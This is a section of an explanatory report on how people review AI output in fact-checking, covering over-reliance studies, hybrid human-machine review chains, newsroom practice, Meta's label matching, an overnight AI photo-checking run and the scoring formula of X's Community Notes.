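### Explanations beside the source

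In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made no significant difference to how often people relied on the model. They gave 208 paid participants eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. One was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with the model's verdict, a certainty score and two documents that participants could click to open.

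A third of the participants also read an explanation of the verdict. The explanation for the windmill claim was that it came from a misrepresented quotation. According to the original, a well-placed windmill could, within three years, generate as much energy as was used to build it. Another third read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and score. Half of the model's verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

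Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. For wrong verdicts, the rate was 39% with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither, differences small enough to be due to chance. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Almost two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seemed to replace some reading, since 83% of the people without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

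The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict CSIRO's. CSIRO's participants saw the explanation instead of the article, while Warren and colleagues showed it alongside the documents. Warren and colleagues also let participants ask for more research, which is easier in a hard case than having to call an answer correct or incorrect.

The conflict with the DeepMind study is harder to explain, because participants there saw quotations and still followed wrong verdicts. One reason may be that the studies used different baselines. DeepMind compared people who saw a verdict with people who saw no AI output. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, all three groups saw a verdict, so any harm it did would have affected them alike. All three groups also had the documents. Warren and colleagues credit the documents with helping people assess the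 model's output critically, which is plausible, but their design cannot show that people would have done worse without them.

Fact-checking models often fail because their search misses the page that matters, and a reviewer who is shown the evidence they found will probably miss it too. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. These participants might have trusted a dubious page full of numbers more than a careful page without any.

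A model's one-word verdict would be easy to hold back until reviewers had seen the claim and the sources and given their own verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research which found that making people decide first can reduce over-reliance. A note is harder to hold back because it is what reviewers are checking, and it contains both the verdict and the explanation. Reviewers could still read the post and the linked pages before the draft note.

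### Model, crowd and expert in sequence

In the designs described so far, a single reviewer or group checks the model's labels. Other designs check claims in stages, so that the cheapest method handles the easy cases and the most expensive handles only what is left. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes two early versions. In one, software used signals from the crowd to choose news items for experts to verify. In the other, a model's analysis of each item determined whether it went to a crowd of laypeople.

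*Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) argues that crowds should handle the early stages of fact-checking. In its data, volunteers sometimes reacted to new false claims faster than experts and found many good sources, so they could flag posts and gather evidence for professionals. In *Combining human intelligence and machine learning for fact-checking* (2023), La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro proposed a framework that interleaves AI, crowd workers and experts. In *Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection* (2024), the same researchers tested several ways of combining language models with crowd workers on 120 statements from PolitiFact. They found that combining the two made truth ratings more accurate and more robust, though the results depended on how many levels the rating scale had between true and false.

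Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out the mathematics of a simple chain. A person and a machine judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, the chain is right with probability

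hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second term covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. The third covers cases where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. The second person is needed only when the first person and the machine disagree, so the average number of people per case is 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)].

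If people are right 80% of the time and the model is right 65% of the time, the chain leaves about 30 errors in the 200 doubtful labels from the earlier example and takes 282 reviews. One independent reviewer per label leaves 40 errors and takes 200 reviews. A majority vote among three people, with the third called only when the first two disagree, leaves about 21 errors but takes 464 reviews. The chain is a reasonable compromise as long as the first reviewer judges the claim before seeing the model's answer.

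Berger and colleagues tested the design on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again, and two sets of forecasts about world events. None involved fact-checking articles or posts. The chain was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets.

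That last result is a problem for anyone who wants human review to improve accuracy. It arises partly because this chain consults people about every case, including those the machine handles well, and two people who make the same mistake can overrule the machine when it is right. Deferral avoids this by sending people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the machine. An organisation could combine the two by using the chain only for doubtful labels, as in the calculation above.

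Any such chain can miss mistakes that the first reviewer and the model share. If a misleading news report fools both, they agree, and nobody looks further. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more similar to one another's than to the model's, so a model can be a more useful second opinion than another person with the same habits.

The chain can also favour one kind of error over another. If the machine labels a post "misleading" only when it is nearly certain, two people usually have to agree before a post ends up with that label, which suits a newsroom that fears wrongly correcting a true claim. If the machine applies the label even at low confidence, one person's agreement is usually enough.

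A similar chain has been useful earlier in fact-checking, when choosing which claims to check. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had an expert and a language model label whether each of 1,615 claims from posts on a white supremacist forum was factual and important enough to check. When the expert and the model disagreed, or when three runs of the model gave three different answers, a second expert decided. The second expert saw both labels in random order without knowing which came from the model, which made it harder to defer to either side.

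The judge had to settle 754 claims, or 46.7% of the total, and chose the first expert's label for 78% of them and the model's for 18%. The whole process took about 2,370 human judgements. For comparison, the researchers had three experts label every claim, with a fourth to settle cases where all three differed, which took about 4,920 judgements. The two sets of final labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80, partly because both included the first expert's labels. The process with the judge still needed only about half as many human judgements, on a task where pairs of experts reached a kappa of only 0.49 to 0.63 with each other.

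### From crowd workers to journalists

Most of these experiments tested laypeople who were paid to take part and had no other stake in the claims. Professionals know where to look for evidence and may be quicker to notice a bad argument. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists.

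Each participant judged eight news items, first alone and then with the output of a simulated AI system. Some saw only the system's truth rating. Others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a short written explanation. The system was designed to be wrong about two of the eight items. People wrote the explanations as an idealised version of what a future system might produce, so they were probably better than a typical model's.

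With the system's help, the crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the system's own 75%. The journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%. Written explanations brought crowd workers close to the journalists' level. On the two items the system got wrong, the journalists were much less likely than the crowd workers to agree with it.

This suggests that laypeople have more to gain from AI help and also more to lose. But the study included only 27 journalists, and only eight to ten of them saw each version of the system. At 88% accuracy, journalists got about seven of the eight items right, which left little room to improve. A test with harder claims might have detected a benefit or harm that this one could not.

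Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern as their participants gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Deferral still worked, and brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. Showing people the evidence no longer helped them with the doubtful sentences, and also showing the model's verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than when they worked unaided. These participants were still crowd workers, and practice does not replace an editor and a published method. But it would be unsafe to assume that skill protects a reviewer from being misled by a model's verdict, even if professionals ask to see how a system reached it.

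## How professional fact-checkers review machine output

Most experiments on over-reliance on AI tested people who judged claims alone. Professional fact-checkers usually work in teams, where a colleague or an editor reads a fact-check before it is published. This second reader may catch a machine's mistake that the first person missed, but usually only by going back to the evidence rather than reading just the finished article.

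### From claim to sign-off

Greta Warren, Irina Shklovski and Isabelle Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists in June and July 2024 for *Show Me the Work*. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelancers. Together they covered five continents. Each described a claim they had checked recently. The group was small and all the interviews were in English, but the researchers heard no new themes after the eighth interview.

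If the hospital claim from British television had come to newsrooms like theirs, monitoring software might have flagged it first. A Nigerian journalist who had used Full Fact's tool for live debates noticed that it tended to pick out sentences with figures or words like "highest", so "90% of people in hospital" would probably have been flagged. At that journalist's organisation, reporters propose claims for a weekly meeting and an editor reviews them before anyone starts work. Most interviewees did not much care how monitoring tools worked, since a person can discard a bad suggestion.

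The fact-checker then looks for primary sources, in this case the hospital statistics. Some interviewees used chatbots to find passages in long documents, but six described bad experiences with asking chatbots to find the evidence itself. A Ukrainian journalist's team asked ChatGPT about public figures in Ukraine and got wrong answers. An American journalist said that even if a tool listed its sources, she would open each one to "make sure it says what the AI says it says".

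Fact-checkers usually decide on a verdict as a group. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published, which a fact-checker there described as a protection against bias. This works best if colleagues examine the evidence separately. If five people read the same machine summary of hospital statistics and none of them checks the statistics themselves, their agreement is little more reliable than one person's judgment.

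Chatbots can also change the text of a fact-check after the team has settled the verdict. Five interviewees whose first language was not English sometimes used chatbots to edit or summarise their writing. A chatbot that shortened "substantially misleading" to "false" would change the verdict on the hospital claim while appearing only to tidy the sentence. A person therefore has to read the final text after the last machine edit. The American journalist fact-checked one story about seven times because she repeated the check for every new draft.

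The table shows a typical arrangement, though small organisations may combine several of these jobs.

| Stage | What a machine may supply | Who reads it | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Possible claims from social media or a live debate | Fact-checkers | An editor |
| Finding evidence | Transcripts, translations, document summaries | The fact-checker, who opens the originals | The fact-checker |
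| Reaching a verdict | A score for whether an image or video is fake | The fact-checker and colleagues | The team or an editor |
| Writing | Summaries and language edits | The fact-checker and a copy editor | An editor |

Written rules mostly match this practice. In *Fact-Checking*, Fengler describes research presented at a German conference in 2026 that compared what fact-checkers said in interviews with the guidelines of 18 organisations. Under both accounts, people were responsible for all content, and the guidelines often prohibited automated production of content. In these newsrooms a machine usually supplies parts of a check that a person is writing, whereas an AI writer on X drafts the whole label.

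### What fact-checkers want to see with a verdict

The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* wanted to check a machine's verdict the way an editor checks theirs. They asked for the sources and the exact passage, video frame or second of audio that had led to the verdict. A Polish fact-checker said a timestamp would save time and could go into the published article, so that readers could look at the suspicious moment themselves.

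Fact-checkers also wanted to be able to repeat the search. For the hospital claim, a useful output might include the search terms, a link to the table with the 36% figure and the reason that table was the right one. It might also warn that the search had not established whether the speakers meant all patients or only those in intensive care, so the fact-checker would know what to ask the hospital service. A model that treats whatever it has found as sufficient does not include this warning.

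Percentages did not meet this need. Several interviewees did not know how tools calculated their confidence scores, and one asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. Another wanted a reason, for example that the only relevant report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. But an Indian fact-checker who was 50% sure something was AI-generated said a tool's high score made them more confident. Five interviewees ran the same material through several detectors to see whether they agreed. This is sensible, but detectors trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

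Seven interviewees wanted to know where the tool came from and especially what data its developers had used to train it. Training data mattered in practice to the Nigerian journalist, who found that most AI tools could not understand African accents. Some organisations couldn't afford paid tools, and some avoided them because readers couldn't repeat the check.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation had to reflect how the model worked. Some would accept a simplified explanation if it pointed readers to real clues in a video. The American journalist worried that a tool's explanation of its method might be made up. For a claim about statistics, a fact-checker can avoid this problem by ignoring the model's explanation and following the links. Avoiding it is much harder with a deepfake detector, because the score may be the main evidence.

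These interviews took place more than two years ago, so some of the complaints about accuracy are probably out of date. Even with better models, editors would still need sources they can open, because they have to be able to defend the article.

### Turning comments into edits

A fact-checker who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning can point it out in a chat, but the model may ignore the comment or lose track of the claim. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) instead tries changing the reasoning directly. The system uses a reasoning model, which writes out a series of steps before answering.

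Software first searches for evidence, then the model produces its steps, a verdict and a short explanation. The expert comments in ordinary language. A second, smaller model classifies each comment as one of three edits: removing a step, rewriting a step, or adding general guidance at the end. The system deletes the old verdict, and the first model continues from the edited steps to a new verdict. The expert can then comment again.

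In one example, the model relied on an inauthentic source and overstated what its evidence showed. The professional fact-check mentioned that source only as a place where the claim was spreading, and distinguished a ban on assault weapons from a ban on all guns. With the new system, an expert could have the step that relied on the source removed and the step about the ban rewritten. In a chat, both faulty steps would remain in the text the model processes before it answers again.

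Sahnan and colleagues offer a proof that editing can do better than chat. Let L* be the lowest expected error the model can reach once the faulty step is gone, and β the extra error that the step causes while it remains. They assume that β is greater than zero. It follows that

best result from chat ≥ L* + β > L* ≥ best result from editing

The result depends mostly on the assumption that a faulty step always does some harm while it stays in view. If so, deleting the step must be better than arguing with it. The proof does not establish how large β is, and it compares the best possible edit with the best possible chat, while a real system may make a bad edit.

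They then tested the system on ExClaim, a collection of 987 claims from four fact-checking websites, and on 172 claims from Snopes that were neither fully true nor fully false. The table shows F1 scores for the verdicts and a score for how well the reasoning matched the professionals' published article. Higher scores are better.

| | Verdicts, ExClaim | Verdicts, Snopes | Reasoning, ExClaim | Reasoning, Snopes |
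|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Comments in a chat | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Comments as edits | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Comments helped both as edits and as chat, but there is only weak evidence that edits produce better verdicts. The difference was 4 points on each collection, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. With larger models, it was often only 2 points. When comments could add guidance but not remove or rewrite anything, the verdict scores fell only to 0.26 and 0.31. Deleting faulty steps, which gives edits their advantage in the proof, therefore accounts for little of the improvement in verdicts.

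The claim that editing produces cleaner reasoning is better supported. Chat scored badly partly because the researchers counted only the reasoning from the last reply. When they joined the reasoning from all the replies and had a model summarise it, chat's scores rose to 0.32 and 0.29, still 4 points below editing on both collections. A single corrected account is also easier to read than several replies for an editor who has to follow the argument before signing off. But the newsroom should keep the earlier versions so the editor can see which mistakes the fact-checker had to remove.

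In the tests behind these scores, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the comments in place of human experts. It had access to the published fact-check, so the scores measure how well the system uses comments from a reviewer that already has the answer. Even with that help, the system's verdicts often differed from the professionals', partly because the websites use closely related labels such as "mixture" and "mostly false".

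Sahnan and colleagues also ran a small test with two professional fact-checkers and three researchers who specialise in automated fact-checking. The test used 14 claims, and each participant gave three rounds of comments in both versions. Participants generally preferred editing and found it took less effort. They rated the usefulness of this kind of collaboration for speeding up fact-checking at 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "it has potential".

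The fact-checkers' complaints are probably more informative than the rating. One participant's comment led to the wrong edits, and the reasoning was then hard to correct. The model also confused direct quotations with a journalist's paraphrase, an error that participants considered unacceptable in a fact-check. When the evidence was insufficient, the model often speculated. Participants were told to treat the evidence as sufficient, so the test left out searching for more evidence, which is a large part of the job.

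### How many people are available to review

Careful review needs staff, and most fact-checking organisations have few. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of the network's members. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 35.5% had five or fewer. During 2025, 38.3% cut full-time staff and 23.4% added some. In a team of three, having a second person repeat a check occupies a third of the staff.

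AI use grew over the same period. Of the organisations, 53.3% had adopted AI tools, and another 27.7% had tested but not adopted them. The share that used no AI fell from 20% to 5.1% in a year. Research was the most common use, at 77.4%, followed by translation at 55.5%. Only 30.7% used AI for writing or editing.

Half of the organisations had formal guidelines for AI, up from 32% in 2024, and another 27% were preparing some. IFCN is less satisfied with disclosure, because only 40% said they told readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact-check. But 51.5% said the question did not apply to them and just 4.6% said they did not tell readers, so about nine in ten of those that answered yes or no said they did. Deciding what counts as significant may be the harder problem, because a machine-translated document could determine the verdict even if a person wrote the whole article.

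These figures cover the tools organisations use and the rules they have, but not how often fact-checkers open the original source behind a machine summary or how many errors editors find.

### One check and many labels

After a professional fact-checker labels one post on Meta's platforms, software can extend the label to others. *How Fact-Checkers Are Becoming Machine Learners* (Skop and Schjøtt Hansen, 2024) examines the human side of this programme through interviews with 18 fact-checkers in eight countries and four months of weekly visits to Denmark's TjekDet. After investigating a post, a fact-checker writes an article about it and chooses a label from Meta's list: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, True or Satire.

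Software then looks for other posts with the same content. EFCSN (2025), the European network of fact-checkers, discussed both identical and near-identical copies in a comment to Meta's Oversight Board. Copies can receive the label and be shown to fewer people without any fact-checker seeing them. Only the platform, not the fact-checkers, can remove a post (EDMO, *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU that the Meta fact-checking program helped mitigate*).

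One fact-checking article can lead to labels on many posts, which explains how Meta could label the roughly 35 million Facebook posts in the EU that Mündges compared with Community Notes. For the second half of 2024, Meta reported that more than 150,000 articles had led to labels on more than 27 million Facebook posts in the EU, or about 180 posts per article. At that rate, 35 million labels would need about 194,000 articles. The number of new checks may be lower, since an old article can apply again when a photo resurfaces.

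The ratio of labeled posts to articles varies widely. On Instagram in the same half-year, about 43,000 articles led to labels on about a million posts, or 23 each. Business Standard's *Meta Inc displayed warnings on 200 mn pieces of content on Facebook* reports that 130,000 articles supported warnings on 200 million posts worldwide in the second quarter of 2022, or more than 1,500 each. That count included re-shares, so the ratio depends as much on how Meta counts posts as on how well its software finds copies.

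Matching exact copies saves scarce fact-checkers from reviewing the same doctored photo 180 times. Matching near-identical copies is riskier, because a small change can reverse the meaning. Suppose a fact-checker labels the hospital clip "Missing Context", and a doctor then posts the same clip with a caption giving the correct figure. Software that compares only the video would also put that label on the doctor's correction.

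The doctor's post would then reach fewer people. The warning would stop some readers from sharing it. Meta says that 47% of people on Facebook in the EU who start to share a labelled post do not finish, though some would presumably have changed their minds anyway. The label would also carry the fact-checking organisation's name, although nobody there had seen the post. If the post were an advertisement, Meta would prohibit it. Meta may also restrict advertising by advertisers that repeatedly post material rated False or Altered, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for late 2025.

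Meta's totals don't show how many labels were wrong matches. If 1% of the 27 million labels were wrong matches, about 270,000 posts would have the wrong label, which is more than the number of articles behind all 27 million labels. A mistake in one of those articles would also spread to an average of 180 posts. People could estimate the matching error rate by checking a random sample of matched posts, including some whose captions had changed.

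Fact-checkers have little control over this stage. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) examined how Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok carried out their commitments under the EU's code on disinformation, and concluded that fact-checkers were still excluded from governing the systems they support. Many also depend on Meta for money. Of the 85 organisations that told IFCN what share of their 2025 revenue came from Meta's programme, 37.7% reported more than half.

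Some fact-checkers have tried to improve the software through their labels. Skop and Schjøtt Hansen found that some marked accurate posts "True" when Meta's system had wrongly flagged them as suspicious. In the early days, some did this because they were told to, while others assumed it would help the system learn. Some also found Meta's list of labels too limiting, and either left the programme or published other checks that they thought mattered more to society.

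### An overnight run of 82 photos

Matching can only extend a judgement that someone has already made. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, argues that AI can now do most of the original work too. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), he described leaving an AI agent, which he had tuned on a couple of hundred other items, to check 82 photos from X overnight. The agent had almost finished by morning.

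One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found an interview suggesting they met around 2009. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops in June 2005. A person might take hours to think of checking the shelf, but an editor could confirm the release date in a minute.

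Another photo showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 picture from a film set, in which Cena wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. Both pictures showed the same white car and the same paper in Cena's hand. A reviewer can again compare the two pictures to check whether the agent was right.

The agent could not read SynthID, a watermark that some companies' AI tools put into images. Caulfield checked for it by hand in a few cases, which took about thirty seconds each. In one, the watermark showed that an image of John F. Kennedy's back brace was made or edited with AI. The finished check also included the context that Kennedy did wear a brace and that its role in his death is disputed. The label "AI-generated" alone would have been accurate but could have misled readers about the brace.

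Caulfield calls the results brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated batch process. The examples are good evidence that an agent can find clues most people would miss, but much weaker evidence of how often it is wrong, because Caulfield built the agent, judged its work, chose which checks to publish, and gives no count of errors. Even if all 82 checks were right and the photos were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%.

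When IFCN surveyed professional fact-checkers in February 2026, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier. These answers are evidence of fact-checkers' plans and values, but neither they nor interviews from 2024 can establish what an agent built nine months after the survey can do.

The older argument for keeping people involved is partly about dividing the work. In *Autonomation, not Automation*, Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022) borrowed an idea from Toyota's factories, where machines work alone while people can inspect the results and quickly correct mistakes without watching every step. They interviewed nine Central European fact-checkers in the winter of 2021–22 and concluded that AI should assist with fact-checking, because tasks such as judging a source's credibility still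 needed people. Caulfield's agent now does some of those tasks, but the overnight run otherwise looks rather like the Toyota arrangement.

Caulfield also says that the checks need human validation, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. They differ over how much the machine should do before a person reviews its work. In the Polish newsroom, colleagues discuss the evidence and agree on a verdict. In Caulfield's version, a person starts with a complete and persuasive check, which is when over-reliance is most likely.

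The batch also adds to the reviewers' backlog. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 82 checks, opening the links and looking for anything the agent had missed, the work would take almost 14 hours, or about two working days. That is far less time than doing the checks from scratch, but the agent could produce another 82 each night.

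## How many volunteers' ratings become one decision

X can spread review over more than a million volunteers, but it then has to turn many quick opinions into a single decision. Researchers had some success with averaging ratings when they paid the crowd and chose the claims. On X, volunteers choose what they rate and often take sides, so X uses a formula that gives more weight to agreement between volunteers on opposing sides than to the number who agree.

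### What paid crowds achieved

The mathematical argument for crowds goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about people who vote independently on a question with two possible answers. If each person is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than any one person, and bigger groups do better. When everyone is right 65% of the time, a majority of five is right about 76% of the time and a majority of 25 about 94%.

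Real crowds gain less than this because people tend to get the same claims wrong. In Google DeepMind's experiment, taking the majority verdict of five or six people raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have reached about 90%.

Results varied widely among studies that compared paid crowds with experts. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) put earlier results on a common scale, the share of claims that the crowd correctly sorted into true and false. Crowds in three studies scored 57.1%, 58.0% and 62.7%, not far above a coin toss. Crowds in two others scored 82.6% and 84.1%, close to the best automatic systems of the time. The 82.6% came from a 2021 study of news headlines by Allen and colleagues, which found that the ratings of politically balanced groups tracked the experts' decisions.

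The studies' conditions probably explain much of the gap. The three weaker studies recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks where data quality can be poor. Two of them also asked each worker for 99 judgements, nine for each of 11 statements, some of which were years old. But the study that scored 84.1% also used Mechanical Turk, so the platform can't be the whole explanation. When La Barbera and colleagues repeated two of the weaker studies on a better platform with a better task, the workers agreed with experts significantly more. Because they changed several things at once, it's unclear which change mattered most.

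A larger crowd cancels out random mistakes but not the ones its members share. Politics is an important source of shared mistakes on a platform. Researchers who studied Birdwatch found that contributors tended to rate posts from the opposing political side. Recruiting more people with the same habit would make the average rating more precise without making it less biased.

### The bridging formula

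Birdwatch at first recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a like-minded group could get a note recommended without persuading anyone else. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement they had helped develop at Twitter. The current system builds on it.

The software counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

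predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings. Leniency accounts for some people calling almost everything helpful. The rater's and note's viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. Their product is positive when the signs match, so the formula predicts a better rating, and negative when they differ, so it predicts a worse one. The helpfulness score accounts for the remaining approval that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and publication depends on this score.

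The software adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes alike, without being told how they vote.

In the United States, the resulting scale is clearly political. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted the formula to 133 million ratings. Viewpoints fell on one side of zero for 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress, and on the other side for 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democratic members.

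### Two notes with eight helpful ratings each

Suppose two volunteers write notes on the television clip about unvaccinated hospital patients. Both notes give the correct figure, but one adds that vaccination does lower the risk, while the other accuses the presenters of scaremongering. Each note gets ten ratings, eight of them "helpful". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the overall mean is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of zero, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

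| | Helpful ratings from the + side | Helpful ratings from the − side | Share helpful | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figure with context | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.49 |
| Correct figure with accusation | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.20 |

A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to become Helpful, so only the first passes. The second stays at Needs More Ratings, although the same share of people liked it.

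The scores are easy to check by hand. With viewpoints of +1 and −1, the viewpoint term raises the predicted rating on one side by exactly as much as it lowers it on the other. It therefore disappears when the two sides' averages are averaged with each other. What remains is the overall mean plus the helpfulness score. For the first note, both sides average 0.8, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For the second, the sides average 1 and 0, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. (A small correction, explained below, turns 0.50 into 0.49.)

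The two opponents of the second note therefore count for as much as its eight supporters. If 800 people from the + side had called it helpful, the score would still be about 0.2.

Ratings are harder to interpret when they all come from one side. If eight people with viewpoint +1 call a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the ratings fit a good note just as well as a partisan one. While fitting the formula, the software adds a penalty for every number that moves away from zero. Wojcik and colleagues set that penalty five times as high for helpfulness scores (0.15) as for viewpoints (0.03), so the software attributes one-sided praise mostly to viewpoint. In this case, the note would get a helpfulness score of about 0.12 and a viewpoint of about 0.58, and further praise from the same side would barely change the score.

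Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted missing some good notes to avoid publishing bad ones, because a bad note under a popular post could damage the programme's reputation.

### Why a note needs about ten ratings

The penalties also pull a score towards zero when a note has few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give a simplified version of the calculation:

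score = sum of adjusted ratings / (number of ratings + penalty)

An adjusted rating is the rating minus the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. Suppose every adjusted rating is 0.45 and the penalty is 0.15. After one rating, the score is 0.45 / 1.15, or 0.39, just short of the threshold. After ten, it is 4.5 / 10.15, or 0.44. The penalty matters less as ratings accumulate because it stays the same size.

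In this example, though, a second rating already lifts the score to 0.42, so the penalty on the score can't explain why a note generally needs ten ratings. Most of that requirement must come from other rules. The 2022 version ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and people who had rated fewer than ten notes. It also ran the calculation twice, and after the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of all ratings. If the current filters are similarly strict, a note with ten ratings may have only about five that count.

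Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, list further checks in the current system. A note must have more favourable ratings than unfavourable ones, and its viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5. The reasons raters tick can also block it. Additional versions of the formula cover particular topics and groups of users. A note therefore needs a score of 0.40 in the basic model, but that score does not guarantee publication.

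Papers differ slightly on the lower threshold, the score at which a note becomes Not Helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives −0.08, the same as in 2022, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives −0.05. Readers would not notice the difference, since they see neither rejected nor undecided notes.

The same scoring applies to notes by people and by AI writers. Raters can tell them apart because X marks AI notes with purple text on the rating form.

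### Agreement and truth

According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), a high helpfulness score means that raters with diverse viewpoints perceive the note as helpful. The formula has no term for whether the note is true or its source is reliable. The system depends on raters to check both, and they may well do so, but the software receives only their ratings.

The formula can therefore reject a true note because one side dislikes it, or accept a false note because both sides like it. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from March 2026, describes a worrying version of the second error. Two large groups may disagree about nearly everything except their dislike of a minority. A misleading note about that minority could win support from both, and the formula would count their shared prejudice as agreement between opposing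 sides.

The available evidence suggests that X's system withholds good notes much more often than it publishes false ones. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. The Oversight Board cites another study, in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. The first figure covers only one subject, and notes on breaking news may not be as accurate. Still, one would expect both results from a system designed to be cautious.

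The formula also reduces every disagreement to positions on a single line. The software uses whichever line best explains the ratings, which may not reflect the most important division in a country. An expert who advised the board gave the example of a place with liberal and conservative camps where contributors rate notes according to whether the post contains memes or supports a certain football star. The software would then look for agreement between the player's fans and critics.

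Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in 13 countries the line generally followed the main political division, though in some, such as Japan and Brazil, it also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos looked for a second line by fitting the formula to 212.9 million ratings. They found one that was largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it improved predictions of ratings not used in the fitting, but adding a third line helped little.

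The second line could matter for a note on the hospital clip. Two conservatives might rate most political notes alike but disagree about whether to believe a health service's statistics. A single line would place them close together, so the formula could not record their agreement on a note as agreement between people who differ.

Notes that divide people along this second line are much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line and only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Andreou and Sirivianos found that these unpublished notes had low helpfulness scores with or without the second line in the formula, so adding it would not get them published unless X also changed the rule. Some may be less helpful notes.

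### The notes that never get a decision

By March 2025, contributors had proposed 1.88 million notes on X. Among the notes that called a post misleading, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 11.97% had reached Helpful status and 2.81% Not Helpful. The other 85.22% had no decision.

More ratings would help some of these notes. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, predicted notes' eventual scores. In a test on notes with many ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the current formula to get equally close to the score a note would get from a very large number of ratings. If most raters share a mistake, the new version would reproduce it sooner.

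But a shortage of ratings is only part of the problem. Miller and colleagues looked at human writers' notes that had either reached a decision or collected at least ten ratings. Of these, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% were Not Helpful. The rest, about four in five, had enough ratings for a decision in principle but did not get one.

Notes on political subjects do particularly badly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period, which ran from a month before each vote to a week after it.

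| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
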